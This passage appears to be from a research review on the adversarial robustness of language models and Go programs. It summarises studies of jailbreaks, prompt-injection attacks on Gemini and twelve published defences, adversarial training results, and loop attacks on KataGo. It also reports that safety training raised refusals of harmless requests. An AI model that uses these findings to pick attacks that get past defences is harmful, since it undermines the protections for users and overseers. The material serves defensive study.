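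Every text corresponds to a list of token vectors, while most lists of vectors correspond to no text. If the rules allow any vectors at all, then

robustness to altered vectors ≤ robustness to text.

A successful vector attack puts an upper bound on the model's robustness to vector changes, but it doesn't show that some prompt would also work. A successful text attack puts an upper bound on robustness to both vector changes and prompts. A proof that no change to the vectors is harmful would also cover every prompt.

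An attacker who holds a model's weights can feed altered vectors straight into it, so a vector attack is a real break in that case. Rando and colleagues point out that such an attacker can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. But it can help someone who wants harmful information from a language model, because the altered model may still contain that information. Robustness to prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model with public weights is safe.

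### Gradient attacks fail where plain language succeeds

Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests. The third column covers fluent prompts written by a separate language model. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Fluent prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
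| Standard safety training only | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Token vectors (CAT) | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Activations (LAT) | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| Token vectors and text (MixAT) | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Token vectors, starting from generated prompts (DAT) | 8% | 32% | 36% |

An evaluator who ran only the white-box attack would have put the CAT model's robustness at 96%, when it is at most 12%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training, which covers small changes around a limited set of prompts and misses the many ordinary ways of making the same request. In an image classifier, a gap like this would instead suggest gradient masking.

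Their own method, DAT, adds such requests to the training data, much as synthetic images are added for CIFAR-10. In a separate series of runs, raising the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of fluent prompts from 54% to 22%. When training used the generated prompts without the vector attack, a method that tries many random variations of a prompt still succeeded on 88% of requests.

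Attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, here 64% for DAT, although Hu and colleagues call the combined figures a lower bound. With 100 requests, the sampling margin is about nine points either way. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the training also lowered the share that the model answered, from 66.0% to 46.4% with both CAT and DAT.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

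In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had been published with attack success rates near zero. The table gives the success rates of the researchers' best automated attacks. For defences that work with any model, the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro where the paper lists them.

| Type of defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
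| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, PIGuard 71%, Model Armor 90% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel over 80%, MELON 89% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. On the 80 test cases that Nasr and colleagues used, this training lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but it lowered the success rate of their search attack only from 100% to 96%. The training also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

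These results do not show that adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues fails on language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, the three training-based defences used fixed or weak attacks in training, a method that had already failed to produce robust image classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defense, RPO. GCG succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. One comparison is not enough to rank the two methods, but Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

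They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios tested with both people and the search attack, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. Much of the human advantage comes from pooling many people's attempts. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

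### Gemini before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections paired with safe responses, and also used reinforcement learning. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then ran new attacks against each model, trying to make it leak a user's passport number.

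| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is 47 points, but TAP still nearly always succeeds through the calendar. The training data included the email tool and excluded the calendar tool, which may be why TAP's success rate fell so much more with email. As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, training stopped attacks made of odd strings far better than it stopped attacks in ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

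Shi and colleagues tested the models without the public product's extra safeguards. One added instruction warning the model not to reveal private information lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning.

### Training with renewed attacks

Chen and colleagues came closer to the adversarial training loop that works for images. For each training example, another language model made up to 240 attempts to hijack the current version of the model being trained, and they trained on the best one. They also changed the loss, because Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the model close to the original, which obeys injected instructions. They instead compared the new model with the original model's behaviour on the same input without the injection.

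| Model and test | Attack | Meta-SecAlign's training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, single instructions | Search attack of Nasr and colleagues | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single instructions | TAP | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single instructions | Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, AgentDojo | Search attack of Nasr and colleagues | 78.8% | 8.8% |

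The search attacks had 800 attempts per case. For the larger Qwen model, Chen and colleagues reused the attacks generated for Llama, so generating new ones for each model may not be necessary. Average scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The new loss accounts for part of the gain, reducing attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with the old loss. Training on altered token vectors did not work for Chen and colleagues, although Xhonneux and Günnemann found that it worked against jailbreaks.

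This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can protect a language model against attacks it has not seen, but it gives only an upper bound on robustness. This is because the main tests used automated attacks that existed before the defence, and human attackers had beaten every scenario in the contest held by Nasr and colleagues. The AgentDojo figure comes from 80 cases, seven of which failed.

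### Does white-box optimisation still find the worst case?

Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker working with text has no clear loss to maximise. The attacker must instead use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, and search over discrete tokens. The paper describes the result as close to random search and says that the best attacks now often come from human experts. White-box access remains an advantage in principle, but in practice a failed gradient attack on a language model is weak evidence of robustness.

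They discuss four opposing views:

- The field has not gone backwards, because it has moved from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues reply that if researchers cannot make progress on exact problems, they have little hope with vague ones.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. But harmful knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking parts.
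- Layers of filters and other safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case.

Chen and colleagues measured the best of 800 attempts and found large gains, which weakens that last reply. The AI-written attacks in *Claudini* are also a sign that white-box methods for text may have more room to improve than the argument suggests.

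### Go programs and new opponents

The rules of Go fix which moves are legal and who has won, so researchers don't have to define an attack budget or decide what counts as success. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, by luring it into misjudging groups of stones that form a loop. The opponent otherwise played poorly, and one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

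In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from known attacks to the program's training. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, in case convolutional networks were the cause of the vulnerability. They then trained attackers against each defence. These attackers could run the program's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. "Visits" measure how far the defending program searches before each move.

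| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker's win rate of 81% means that the program would win at most about 19% of its games against its worst possible opponent. Yet the program usually beat the attackers it had trained against, winning over 95% of games against the latest one at 256 visits. The new attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program, and it used another version of the loop. Training against known attackers had taught the program to handle particular loops but not the general idea, which amateurs pick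 up easily.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size alone gives little protection in these studies. Without a defence, the Llama model with 8 billion weights and the Qwen model with 27 billion both failed every time under the search attack on single instructions. After the new training, the attack succeeded 12.3% of the time against Llama and 13.3% against Qwen. The models also differ in design, and only Llama's training renewed the attacks. On another benchmark of agent tasks, attackers succeeded 7.6% of the time against the trained Qwen model and 20.8% against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, though the two ran in different software. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

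The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with no added defences in five scenarios, with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning lowered the share of successful submissions in two scenarios (from 28.8% to 10.7% in one) and raised it in the other three (from 2.9% to 12.8% in one). Each scenario covered a single task, and participants' skill and effort varied.

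Go programs can search more deeply, much as language models can reason for longer, and deeper search helps against some attackers more than others. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker of the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits, and the original loop attack beat an undefended KataGo even at ten million.
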